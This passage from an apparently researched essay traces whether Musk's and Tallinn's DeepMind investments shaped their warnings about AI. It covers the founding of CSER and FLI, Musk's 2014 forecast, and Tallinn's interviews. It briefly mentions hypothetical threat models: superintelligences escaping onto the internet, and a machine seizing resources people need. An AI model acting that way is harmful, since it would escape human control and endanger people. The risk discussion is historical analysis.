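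Reporters immediately raised the question behind the access claim. Re/code's John Paczkowski, whom Bednar quotes, wondered "what the hell is going on over there that has so unsettled him". Bednar also prints Musk's line about keeping an eye on AI, which comes from CNBC, straight after the line about direct exposure, as though both came from the Edge comment. Together, the lines sound as if Musk had invested in order to watch DeepMind and had then reported what he saw, but he never said both things in one place.

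| Date in 2014 | Occasion | Mentions DeepMind? | Grounds for worry | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | CNBC question about Vicarious | Yes, as a company he had watched | Inventors may not foresee the result | None |
| 2 August | Two tweets | No | Bostrom's book | None, but "increasingly probable" |
| 24 October | Audience question at MIT | No | No source; developers are overconfident | None |
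| Mid-November | Private email that Edge posted | Yes, as a way to know the pace | "Direct exposure" to AI companies | Five years, ten at most |

The Edge comment is the only place where Musk cites his access to DeepMind as a reason for alarm. Because he had not written it for the public, it is somewhat better evidence of what he believed than a remark made on stage. But he was still trying to win an argument. Lanier had just described people like him as believers in a myth, and claiming first-hand knowledge is a good answer to that. The sentence about DeepMind therefore fits two of the possible links equally well. The research may have frightened him, or he may have used his connection with the company to make a fear that came from elsewhere more credible.

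Musk didn't need secret information to write what he did about the companies' attitude, since newspapers had reported in January that Google accepted an ethics board as a condition of the purchase. His claim about pace might have required some, but he included no detail that anyone could check later. He had also stopped being a DeepMind shareholder ten months earlier. Unless Hassabis or someone else was still keeping him informed, his knowledge of the company's work was getting out of date, while the public was learning more. In October DeepMind had published its neural Turing machine, a neural network that learns to store information in a separate memory and read it back. When a LessWrong reader asked what at DeepMind could justify the forecast, another pointed to that work and to the company's continuing research on reinforcement learning, both of which anyone could read about.

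Musk's five-year forecast is harder to explain from public sources. Bostrom's book reports surveys in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040, and Bostrom thought the experts had put too little weight on later dates. According to the LessWrong post, MIRI, an organization devoted to AI risk, also considered it reasonable to think AI was further off. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book in August, but he must have got the five-year figure elsewhere. The obvious candidates are conversations with people at AI companies and his own habit of expecting things soon.

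Days later, on 19 November, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invited Musk to a private dinner with two of the company's leading AI researchers, who tried to talk him out of his fears. Metz reports that Musk did not change his mind. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told the table, according to Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. In Metz's account, Musk does not cite anything he had seen at DeepMind, though this is one guest's recollection of a long conversation. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. The request does not contradict his email, which was not about narrow AI such as self-driving software.

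### The forecast after five and ten years

Musk's five-year timeframe ended in November 2019 and his ten-year limit in November 2024. He never defined "something seriously dangerous". He presumably meant a general AI that its makers could not control, since he had excluded narrow AI and went on to mention superintelligences escaping into the internet. Some LessWrong readers pointed out that a much smaller disaster would also fit the phrase. His statement could also mean only that the risk would become real within five years, and almost no outcome could prove that wrong.

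No general AI had escaped anyone's control by November 2019. In 2018, Metz wrote that superintelligence appeared to be decades away, and Hassabis told him that the threat was not here yet and that Musk's views were extreme. One reader returned to the LessWrong post to say that the prediction had been wrong, "happily!", and another replied that the ten-year part was still open.

Musk was closer to right about the pace. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go. Leading researchers had expected this to take another decade, and two weeks before the announcement LeCun had called such a machine unlikely. DeepMind researchers posted a paper on a Go-playing neural network in December 2014, so that work must have been under way when Musk wrote to Brockman. Someone who really had direct exposure to the company then could have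 had good reason to expect faster progress than outsiders did, but nothing Musk said that year suggests he knew about the Go research.

By 2024 AI had changed far more. ChatGPT had spread faster than any earlier app, and Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. But the event he seemed to have in mind had still not happened, as his own later forecasts imply. A reader of the LessWrong post quotes him as saying that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and according to Teslarati he said in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. He thought in 2024 that general AI was still to come, so he can't have thought it had already gone seriously wrong.

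The forecast had not come true after five years or, on the most natural reading, after ten. It still looks better than the views of many who dismissed it. In 2018 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. That view would have been a poor guide to the next few years.

Musk's failed prediction counts against the idea that he had seen something decisive at DeepMind, because the people who had seen everything there expected less. The Oxford Martin School page quotes Hassabis as predicting that by the end of the decade machines would learn "basic vision, basic sound processing, basic movement control, and basic language abilities". His prediction covered almost the same period as Musk's five years and was much closer to what happened. Legg, who expected AGI sooner than most researchers,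 had written on his blog at the end of 2011 that 2025 was the most likely single year for human-level AI and put the average of his estimate at 2028. Musk's outer limit of 2024 was earlier than either date, so if he got his timescale from DeepMind's founders, he shortened it.

How much the miss should count depends on how accurate Musk's predictions are when he has good information. Weiss reports that Musk said in the CNBC interview that the first people could go to Mars in 10 to 12 years. Musk runs SpaceX and could hardly have had better access to its plans, but that period ended in June 2026 and nobody has gone.

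Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful forecaster misses 20% of the time with real inside information and 80% of the time without it. If we start with a 50% chance that the forecaster had such information, a miss lowers it to 20%. Musk tends to expect things too soon, so suppose he misses 70% of the time with real information and 90% without it. His miss then lowers the chance only from 50% to about 44%.

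Even if Musk's access to DeepMind caused his warning, the warning could still be wrong. He might have watched DeepMind's programs improve quickly for a year, assumed they would keep improving at the same rate, and become frightened. Someone might describe that kind of improvement as "close to exponential." But a short run of rapid gains on video games gives almost no information about how many unsolved problems remain before a machine can do everything a person can, and he needed to know that to put a date on the danger.

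## The founding records of CSER and FLI

Tallinn was warning publicly about AI almost three years before Musk's CNBC interview. On 30 August 2011, he spoke in Copenhagen at a conference of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research on basic problems in physics. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder heard the talk and described it the next day in a Backreaction blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). By her account, Tallinn feared that AIs smarter than people would wipe out humanity, and had no doubt that someone would build such an AI in the near future.

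### The taxi in Copenhagen

CSER began with a conversation at the same conference. The philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi to the conference dinner with Tallinn, according to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015). Price told the story in a New York Times essay of 27 January 2013, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), dating the ride to "the summer before last". The evidence for the ride is Price's own account, but Hossenfelder's post independently places Tallinn in the right city at the right time.

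The ride therefore took place nearly four months before Tallinn joined DeepMind's board, so nothing he told Price came from board papers. He probably did not own any of the company's shares yet, but he may already have known about it. In a phone call with Karnofsky that May, he had said he would look to "neuroscientists and AGI startups" for important advances, and Hassabis was a neuroscientist who ran an AGI startup.

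Tallinn told Price he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. In the United States, each causes a little over a fifth of all deaths. Taken literally, this was the "double digits" estimate he had given Karnofsky in May. When the University of Cambridge announced CSER in November 2012, it quoted a slightly different version from Price. In that version, Tallinn thought an AI accident was the more likely cause of death, but only "in his pessimistic moments".

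### Why Price listened

Price already knew of Good's argument, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone with his feet "so firmly on the ground in the software business".

Tallinn owed that reputation to Skype. Price's essay introduces him as one of the team that built it, and describes Cambridge colleagues queuing to thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. Price told Hebden that he started the conversation because he was in a taxi with one of Skype's founders. DeepMind could hardly have impressed Price in August 2011, when it was less than a year old and almost unknown.

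Tallinn's role at DeepMind could have added to his standing later. He had been a director for 13 months when Price's essay appeared, and anyone could look that up at Companies House, so confidentiality doesn't explain why Price left it out. Price may not have known, or he may have thought his readers wouldn't recognize the company's name. Mentioning it would also have complicated Price's story, because Tallinn would have had to explain why he was warning about AGI while part-owning a company trying to build it.

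Tallinn's reputation from Skype got him a hearing, but it did not settle the question for Hossenfelder or Price. Hossenfelder, who heard a similar warning from him that week, thought AI was much further off than he did and wrote that she wasn't taking the question very seriously. Even Price said in his essay that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi.

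### From a lecture to a centre

Price was moving to Cambridge to take up a chair in philosophy. He already knew Martin Rees, a cosmologist there who was master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had published *Our Final Century*, a book about threats to humanity, in 2003, and his work focused mostly on biotechnology. Price thought he could be a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn. Tallinn had the argument about AI and a practical reputation, Rees had scientific authority and a wider list of dangers, and Price had the time and inclination to bring them together.

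According to Hebden, Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that the three could meet, and during the visit they agreed to set up CSER. The lecture was almost certainly *The intelligence stairway*, which the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) hosted on 1 February 2012. Tallinn had then been on DeepMind's board for 40 days. The event page lists him as a co-founder of Skype and gives his affiliation as Ambient Sound Investments, an investment company he owned with other former Skype engineers.

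In Tallinn's stairway, each step is a process that shapes the future and then produces something better at shaping it. Evolution produced humans, whose technology now changes the planet faster than evolution does. The next step would be computers smarter than their makers, and people would lose control of the future. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012), a report of the lecture for the Centre for Science and Policy, says that an ecological catastrophe would then be almost inevitable. Nobody regulated work on such computers, so Tallinn wanted governments to guard against an accident of this kind, in effect asking for rules that would bind a company he helped to direct.

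Loveless reports an estimate that about 300 people in the world might be able to create AGI. The estimate might have come from inside the industry, since DeepMind was hiring and a company trying to recruit such people has a good reason to count them. But Tallinn had talked to AI developers before he joined the board, and anyone could make a rough count from the programmes of a few conferences.

Loveless also reports that Tallinn expected AGI to emerge by accident, from a bug in an AI program. That would be a strange view for a director of DeepMind, whose staff were trying to build AGI on purpose. It also conflicts with Tallinn's emails to Karnofsky, which describe AGI as the product of a long software project. Loveless may have confused AGI causing an accident with AGI emerging by accident. Loveless's report defines AGI as machines with self-awareness, which was not Tallinn's definition in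 the emails, so it is a doubtful guide to his exact views.

CSER's founding could be dated to several points. The university first made the plan public in April 2012, according to the LessWrong post *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), and the centre's website followed in June. Newspapers covered it only in late November, after a fuller announcement. The launch was then still planned for the following year, according to Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012). CSER had an impressive list of advisers but neither long-term funding nor a building, and its first three researchers had still not arrived in April 2015. Its founding texts were therefore written partly to raise funds, and had to persuade donors and sceptical academics that the subject was respectable.

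### The case CSER made

The announcement began with Good's 1965 paper on machines that improve themselves. Price and Tallinn then argued that biology had shown that ordinary matter can think, and that a thinking object can fit inside a skull. The skull limits human intelligence, while computers keep getting more powerful, so they thought it irresponsible to assume that computers would never pass that limit. They thought the critical moment might come when computers could write programs as well as people do. Price compared the possible result to the fate of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, not because people are hostile to them.

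Price's essay develops the argument in three claims:

1. The level and shape of human intelligence are accidents of biology. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 1,000 calories a day.
2. That intelligence is also the reason people dominate the planet, and it has stayed much the same for many thousands of years.
3. Technology will probably find a way around the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that do the same things faster and better.

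If all three are true, what has kept human life on a familiar course is about to change, and Price saw no good reason to be confident that people would come through the change well.

He then answered several objections. To people who say that nobody knows what intelligence is, Price replied that the definition doesn't matter, because the danger comes from what a machine can control. Others say that a computer will never write philosophy or appreciate beauty, but Price thought it may not need to do either to be dangerous. A machine with the simple goal of making furniture could work out that it would make far more by seizing resources that people need to live.

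The objection most relevant to the access claim is that AI had a poor record. A striking result from DeepMind would have been the natural reply, and Price's co-founder had been on the company's board for over a year. Price instead returned to biology, arguing that the brain's methods can be studied and so, in principle, copied. He also challenged sceptics to say where machines would have to stop. If a machine could match a fish or an early mammal, he asked, what did biology do next that no machine could?

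This is a good answer to people who think machines can never be intelligent, but it doesn't help much against someone who thinks intelligent machines are 300 years away, because it doesn't establish a date. Price admitted he had no great expertise on AI and fell back on Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if a crash is unlikely.

A date is the thing a DeepMind director was best placed to add. However, the statements about timing that surround Tallinn get vaguer after he joined the board:

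| Date | Occasion | What the record gives |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Tallinn's email to Karnofsky | At least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades |
| August 2011 | Hossenfelder's summary of his Copenhagen talk | No doubt that AI will arrive in the near future |
| 23 December 2011 | | *Tallinn becomes a DeepMind director* |
| February 2012 | Loveless's summary of his Cambridge lecture | Probability unknown, but above zero |
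| November 2012 | Price, in CSER's announcement | "this century or next" |

If the board papers had alarmed him, we would expect the opposite. This isn't strong evidence, since only the first entry is in Tallinn's own words and people tend to speak more carefully on behalf of a university. But his argument also changed little between his February lecture and the November announcement, during which time he spent almost ten months on DeepMind's board. The lecture abstract states that technological progress has largely replaced evolution as the dominant force shaping the future, and the announcement repeats this in nearly the same words.

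The announcement, Price's essay, and the lecture's abstract and report don't mention DeepMind or anything it had built. We can infer little from the missing results, because Tallinn had a duty of confidentiality. Donors couldn't have checked a secret result anyway, whereas anyone could check an argument about brains. The omission of Tallinn's DeepMind job title is more informative, because the title was public and CSER was looking for ways to make its founders sound credible. The founders evidently thought his connection to Skype gave him enough credibility, or never considered DeepMind.

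Hebden's April 2015 article mentions DeepMind, but only because its founders had recently joined those voicing concern about advanced AI. By then Google had owned the company for more than a year.

### FLI's launch at MIT

Tallinn was also one of FLI's five founders, as CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reported. The others were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist in California; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher married to Tegmark; and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Krakovna went to work on AI safety at DeepMind, but only after 2014. Tegmark and Aguirre had earlier founded FQXi, whose Copenhagen conference brought Price and Tallinn together. CSER and FLI both grew out of a small circle of people, many of them physicists, who were already in touch in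 2011.

FLI officially launched on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion in an MIT lecture hall, chaired by the actor Alan Alda. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) explains that the institute was created because the coming decades promised dramatic progress in technologies from synthetic biology to AI, with great benefits and great risks. FLI's mission statement, which CSER quoted, was broader still, with references to "safeguarding life" and "optimistic visions of the future".

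This launch is a better test of DeepMind's value as a credential than anything CSER published in 2012. Tallinn had left DeepMind's board by then, and Google's purchase of the company had made news around the world four months earlier, so an audience would have recognised the name. Tegmark still introduced him as a founding engineer of Skype who gave money to organisations working on existential risk. FLI's introduction therefore made no use of any public authority that Tallinn's DeepMind shares may have given his warnings.

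On the panel, the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek covered near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn covered long-term AI and the singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. The organisers gave Tallinn the subject he had been reading about since 2007, although he was the obvious person to ask about the state of the technology, having just spent two years on the board of one of the world's most advanced AI companies. He was better known for the long-term subject, and he might not have been free to discuss recent work, since a director's duty of confidentiality continues after he leaves the board.

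### Did CSER or FLI bring the argument to Musk?

Musk and Tallinn had DeepMind in common, and later both institutes. Musk joined the advisory boards of CSER and FLI, and he gave FLI $10 million in January 2015. The people he met this way could have persuaded him that AI was dangerous without any help from DeepMind. Whether they did depends on the order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Hassabis suggests to Musk that AI belongs on his list of threats |
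| November 2012 | CSER's founders make international news |
| End of 2013 | Musk tries to stop Google from buying DeepMind |
| January 2014 | Musk, in a published interview, calls himself more optimistic than Rees |
| 24 May 2014 | FLI launches |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk warns about AI on CNBC |
| 2 August 2014 | Musk recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| 1 September 2014 | Latest date by which Musk is a CSER adviser |
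| January 2015 | Musk gives FLI $10 million |

If Isaacson's account of the 2012 meeting is right, neither institute gave Musk the idea. FLI did not exist yet, and CSER was at most a website and a few announcements. Either could still have strengthened a worry he already had. The remark about Rees suggests that Musk knew something about a CSER founder's views by January 2014, before any sign that Musk was advising the centre. But Rees had been writing gloomy books for a decade, so Musk could have known about him without having heard of CSER.

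The exact date Musk joined CSER is unknown. In late October 2014 CSER said that he had joined "several months ago". University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014), a blog post of 1 September, already lists him as an adviser alongside Hawking and Tegmark, so he probably joined between the spring and the end of August. If he joined in May, conversations with people at CSER could have prompted his remarks on CNBC in June, but if he joined in August, CSER may well have invited him because of what he had already said. A copy of the centre's list of advisers from early June 2014 would largely settle which came first.

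The later date seems slightly more likely, given how CSER chose its advisers. Price told Hebden that the centre recruited people "who are extremely well-respected" so that the subject would not look flaky. Musk, a famous engineer who had just warned about AI on television, was an ideal candidate. If CSER recruited him for his name, he may also have had very little to do with the centre. When CSER reported his "demon" remark that October, it explained that he had invested in Vicarious to keep an eye on AI. He had said the same about DeepMind in the same interview, but CSER left that out, even though one of its founders had been on DeepMind's board.

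The people around the two institutes may also have influenced Musk. Hawking's essay on AI in the spring of 2014 had three co-authors, including Tegmark and Wilczek, and appeared within weeks of FLI's launch. Bostrom was one of CSER's advisers. Musk could have picked up the argument from any of them, in print or in person, during the months when he began to speak out. This would explain why he used Bostrom's vocabulary by October, but not why he claimed, in the email to Edge, that people without direct exposure to DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was moving.

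Tallinn himself is another possible channel. He and Musk were shareholders in the same small company for at least part of 2013, and both knew Hassabis. If they met through DeepMind and Tallinn then talked to Musk about AI, access did matter, but it gave Musk an acquaintance rather than a research result. Neither institute's founding texts mention such a conversation, but a launch announcement wouldn't be expected to include private talks between investors.

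The date Musk joined FLI's advisory board is less clear. He was not on the launch panel, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, did not name him among the board members taking part. This is only weak evidence that he joined later.

Musk gave the $10 million in January 2015, too late for it to explain any of the 2014 warnings. FLI held a conference on the future of AI from 2 to 5 January, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, and Musk and DeepMind's three founders attended. His gift paid for a new research programme, which awarded $7 million to 37 projects in its first round, an average of about $190,000 each.

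Musk's stake in DeepMind may have helped to pay for his gift to FLI. At a sale price of $650 million, his 3.1% of the company was worth about $20 million, four times what he had invested and twice what he gave to FLI. He was rich enough to make the gift anyway, so the sale is better evidence of where the money may have come from than of why he gave it.

How FLI spent the money is a better clue to Musk's thinking. It gave grants to outside researchers, a sensible response to the argument, made by CSER, FLI and Bostrom, that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. But the grants did nothing about Google owning DeepMind. For that Musk would need a rival laboratory, and later in 2015, as Metz notes, he helped create OpenAI.

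## What Tallinn has said about his route to DeepMind

In interviews from 2018 to 2026, Tallinn told much the same story about how he came to fear AI. He read Yudkowsky's essays, met him, accepted his argument, and only then got to know Hassabis. If that is right, his worry led him to invest in DeepMind, not the other way round.

### Persuaded before DeepMind existed

Tallinn's fullest account is in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an April 2026 episode of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold. In 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype and looking for something new to do, Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essays. There were about a thousand, scattered through a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn's reading program sorted them by date and added a note to each link so he knew whether to click it. It also cut off the comments after Yudkowsky's last reply. Tallinn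 eventually decided that Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read, and emailed him. They met in 2009, and after that Tallinn was "sold".

In April 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, he said he had looked for flaws in Yudkowsky's arguments at that meeting and found none. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he had been a sceptic until then, and that the meeting took place in March 2009 in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Popular Science places it in a bakery café instead.

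DeepMind was incorporated eighteen months later, in September 2010. Even if Tallinn's date for the meeting is a year off, the meeting would still have happened before the company existed.

Tallinn believes he has known Hassabis since about 2011. He said in 2023 that he walked up to Hassabis at a conference, they started talking, and they became friends. He also said he was an investor in DeepMind and "eventually" a board member, which suggests that he invested some time before he joined the board. The company's filings suggest that he got his first shares and his board seat within a week of each other. He may have been speaking loosely about events 11 years earlier, or he may have bought shares from an existing holder before he joined the board.

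### Looking for a bug

At a conference in San Francisco in 2018, Tallinn said the main idea that persuaded him was recursive self-improvement, which Good described in 1965. He pictured it as a laboratory accident in which researchers build a system that learns how to learn, it starts improving how it learns, and soon nobody can turn it off.

Tallinn tested the argument much as he would test a program. He said that programming had given him a sense of when a thought is fully specified, because a computer won't fill in a missing step. He checks whether a metaphor in an argument equates two different things. If he can't find such a bug, he gives the argument some probability of being right. Programming had also taught him to distrust his own confidence, because programmers often feel sure that their code is right, then run it and find that it isn't.

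This method can find flaws in someone's reasoning, but it can't check factual premises, such as how quickly an AI could improve itself. Tallinn also couldn't test Yudkowsky's argument by running it, as he could with a program. He didn't need access to an AI company to be persuaded, but he did need evidence about real systems to judge how soon the danger might come. DeepMind's board papers could have given him some of that evidence.

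By 2018 Tallinn was less certain of his views. He also took seriously the idea that deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers, might produce machines as clever as people but unable to understand themselves well enough to redesign themselves. That would make sudden, runaway self-improvement in a laboratory less likely, though people would still no longer be the best planners on the planet. He said his views had changed because more people had entered the field and made plausible arguments, and he didn't cite anything he had seen at DeepMind.

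### How good is his memory?

The earliest of these interviews took place nine years after the meeting with Yudkowsky. People also often ask Tallinn to explain why he campaigns against the race to build AGI but has owned shares in two of the leading companies in it. If his worry came first, the investments look like part of his safety work. People who tell a story many times also tend to tell it consistently, so agreement between his interviews is weaker evidence than agreement between separate witnesses would be.

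Records from 2011 support his account, though. His debate with Karnofsky and his Copenhagen talk both came months before he joined DeepMind's board. The support for 2010 is another recollection, but from someone other than Tallinn. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn in 2018 and 2023, recalled that when they first met in 2010, Tallinn would spend time with anyone who had an interesting idea about AI.

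Fortune has published the opposite account. In *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) wrote that investing in DeepMind "first ignited" Tallinn's concerns, as it had Musk's. The emails to Karnofsky rule this out for Tallinn. Kahn had interviewed Tallinn, but about a gift to another AI company, and the sentence about DeepMind is not a quotation. The same passage calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI, whereas Semafor reports that he offered to fund OpenAI's safety research but ultimately put no money in. Kahn's article is structured around a comparison between Tallinn and Musk, and he may have overstated their similarity.

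### Why he bought shares in companies he feared

Tallinn gave money and lent his reputation to Yudkowsky's arguments. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he also wanted "a foot in the door" at companies that might build something dangerous.

The interview closest in time to the sale is CIO's *Future of Life* (April 2015). By then Tallinn had invested in DeepMind, Dextro and Vicarious, which Musk had also backed. He described himself as in the middle, trying to seem reasonable both to the people worried about AI and to the companies building it. He thought it was too early for specific rules.

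He gave a fuller explanation in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). He joked that he invested in AI companies so he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, and said he had literally done so. He called a small investment a "ticket" to talk to people. He found that researchers were often more concerned than their bosses, and he hoped that trust between researchers at different companies might later make it easier for the companies to cooperate.

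His other reason was to change who owned the companies. A venture capital firm invests other people's money, much of it from pension funds and endowments, and has a legal duty to make a profit for them. If a founder wants to turn down a lucrative but dangerous contract, the firm's investors could sue it for agreeing. Tallinn invests his own money, so he can accept a loss. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". When he pitches to founders, he promises not to push them into a defence contract they feel uneasy about, and he says they usually respond well.

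Tallinn's stake of about 1% limited what he could achieve at DeepMind. It was enough to get him inside the company, but it displaced very little of other investors' money, because Thiel's venture fund owned 27%. His board seat gave him far more influence over DeepMind's direction than his votes as a shareholder did.

The investment also made money. At a sale price of $650 million, 1% of DeepMind was worth about $6.5 million. When EstBAN, a network of Estonian business angels, asked Tallinn about his biggest successes in *Interview with Jaan Tallinn* (2021), he named DeepMind first. This doesn't show that he invested for profit, since he could have been worried about AI and also thought the shares were cheap.

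Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that being an investor and director at DeepMind also made other AI companies easier to get into. His DeepMind shares seem to have given him credibility mainly with people who were building AI. CSER and FLI had introduced him to the public as a founder of Skype.

### What he has said about DeepMind itself

Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board for two years but has said little about it. In these interviews, he doesn't describe a board meeting, a demonstration of the Atari program, or a conversation about safety with Hassabis or Legg, and he doesn't claim any part in the safety terms of the sale to Google. He comes closest to discussing DeepMind's research in a 2019 Palladium interview, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*.

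| Interview | What Tallinn says about DeepMind | Is it about the years before the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| CIO, 2015 | He invested in it | Only the investment |
| Palladium, 2019 | It added safety research late; a sceptic there gave up a 300-year estimate | Unclear |
| EstBAN, 2021 | It is his most prominent success as an investor | Only the investment |
| The Cognitive Revolution, 2023 | He introduced himself to Hassabis; its safety culture is weaker than Anthropic's | Only the introduction |
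| Manifold, 2026 | Hassabis planned to build a lead and spend it on safety | Probably |

The sceptic worked at DeepMind and had told Tallinn that AGI felt at least 300 years away, because the tools were so slow that he typically had to wait a week for the result of an experiment. By 2019 the sceptic no longer believed that estimate. Outsiders would have found it hard to learn how long DeepMind's experiments took, so this is the kind of thing someone could learn through access to the company. But Tallinn was describing another man's change of mind, and he dated the conversation to "a few years ago", which could easily mean after the sale.

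In 2026, Tallinn told Manifold that during his first ten years in AI safety he had taken part in "crazy-sounding startups that are actually making surprising progress". DeepMind was probably one of them. If its progress surprised him, he may well have concluded that AGI was closer than he had thought. However, he mentioned the startups to explain why those years were so much fun, unlike his current work of talking to politicians.

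Tallinn's published forecasts don't show that he became more alarmed while he was a director. In June 2011 he gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. In 2019 he told Palladium that his median was in the 2040s and that he couldn't put the chance for the next ten years below 1%. The two forecasts are compatible, since someone with a median in the 2040s could still give a 10% chance by 2031. Only his later interviews are clearly more urgent. When The Cognitive Revolution asked him in 2023 how real progress had changed his thinking, he talked about training methods that people understand less and less, and about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which was already available to the public. He said the shape of the cliff was starting to appear through the fog. By April 2026 he thought AGI was probably years away, not decades.

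Tallinn may also not be easily frightened by demonstrations. In the 2021 interview he said that code doesn't feel dangerous to him when he looks at it. Five years later he said that he worries about AI risk only through deliberate reasoning, that his intuition is "kind of clueless" about it, and that he doesn't lose sleep over it. If he saw the Atari program learn to beat a person at Pong, it could have changed his reasoning, but it probably didn't scare him.

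Tallinn told Palladium that OpenAI had formed largely around its safety effort, whereas DeepMind "tacked this capability on later". He presumably meant that DeepMind's founders were slow to hire people to work on safety, since they had worried about superintelligence from the beginning. He had been one of at most six directors, and his presence had not been enough to make safety research central to the company from the start. He vouched for DeepMind's safety researchers, whom he talked to often, but wasn't sure how well the company would use their work. In 2023 he said that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started during the pandemic, had much more of a safety culture.

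The January 2014 sale seems to be when an investor like Tallinn would have been most useful. He was still a director, and the condition against military use is close to the promise he makes to founders. Nothing he says in these interviews shows that he strongly supported the condition, though he may have.

Tallinn's silence is only moderate evidence that he saw nothing alarming. His duty of confidentiality still applied, and his interviewers mostly asked about the present. By 2023 he said he didn't have much visibility into DeepMind. But the Atari results had been public since 2013, so he could have said that watching that work had changed his mind, and when people ask how he came to worry, he talks about Yudkowsky instead.

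### Does careful money speed up AI?

The obvious objection to Tallinn's strategy is that his money helps companies build AI faster, whatever he intended. Tallinn has called this a dilemma. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he tried to invest just enough to have a voice. In an earlier episode of Manifold, he said he was always a small investor because he didn't want to accelerate the companies.

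In the 2021 interview, his main reply to the objection was that if he didn't invest, the companies would "get money from others." If so, his investment changes who owns the company but not how much it can spend.

Whether this works depends on how much money other investors offer. Suppose a company wants to raise $10 million and other investors have offered $15 million. If Tallinn puts in $1 million, the others put in $1 million less, and the company still raises $10 million. But if they have offered only $8 million, his $1 million raises the total to $9 million.

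DeepMind was probably somewhere between these two cases. It had trouble raising money by late 2012, so Tallinn's reply is weaker for DeepMind than for the famous AI companies of the 2020s. But he invested only a small amount, and DeepMind would very likely have survived without it. His 1% probably did little to speed DeepMind up or to displace careless investors. The best argument for the investment is therefore that it gave him access, which didn't depend on the size of his stake.

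Tallinn told EstBAN that promising companies want the benefit of his brand. If his name helps a company hire people or find customers, he speeds it up even if all his money replaces what other investors would have put in.

Anthropic is a harder case for Tallinn because he led its first big funding round, of $124 million. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings, because it was great to have a company focused on safety but "this is proliferation". He turned down a board seat, and said in 2026 that it would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at FLI. He had accepted a similar conflict at DeepMind, where he was a director when he co-founded CSER.

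His donations, like his investments, may have the side effect of making AI more capable. In the earlier Manifold episode, he said that advances in AI safety go almost straight into making AI more capable, since someone who understands a system better can also get more out of it. By 2026 he was saying that it is much easier to be sure of having an impact than to be sure the impact is good.

### Why he thinks the plan failed

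Tallinn told Semafor in April 2023 that "Plan A failed." FLI had just published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed it. He complained that people at these companies were worried in private but avoided acting on it in public. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work.

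He gave numbers that month on The Cognitive Revolution. He put the chance of a disaster that ends all life at between 1% and 50% for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, with 7% as a middle figure. He expected that about five or six more such increases were possible, and said that by then people would more likely be dead than alive. At 7% each, however, six increases would leave a 65% chance of survival (0.93⁶), and it would take ten to bring that below half. But a 35% chance of killing everyone would still justify his view that a good safety culture isn't enough.

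In 2026 Tallinn told Manifold that Hassabis had once planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use the time to make AI safe. The size of the lead would limit how long DeepMind could pause before a rival overtook it. Tallinn said that the plan stopped working when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI. Researchers and ideas moved between the companies, so none of them got far ahead, and any one that slowed down would drop out of the race.

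The plan might have failed anyway. Hassabis would have had to recognise the right moment to stop, and after January 2014 he would also have needed Google's permission. Tallinn said in 2023 that being a Google subsidiary was a big constraint on DeepMind. But if he is right about the rivals, DeepMind's two worried investors helped to defeat its safety plan, because Musk helped to create OpenAI and founded xAI, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round.

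## Later accounts of what Musk learned from DeepMind

Tallinn traces his fear of AI to Yudkowsky's essays, while Musk's is usually attributed to a lunch with Hassabis in 2012. Journalists, biographers and Musk's lawyers have since given several versions of that lunch. The versions differ on which ideas came from whom, and there are fewer independent sources than versions.

### The lunch at SpaceX

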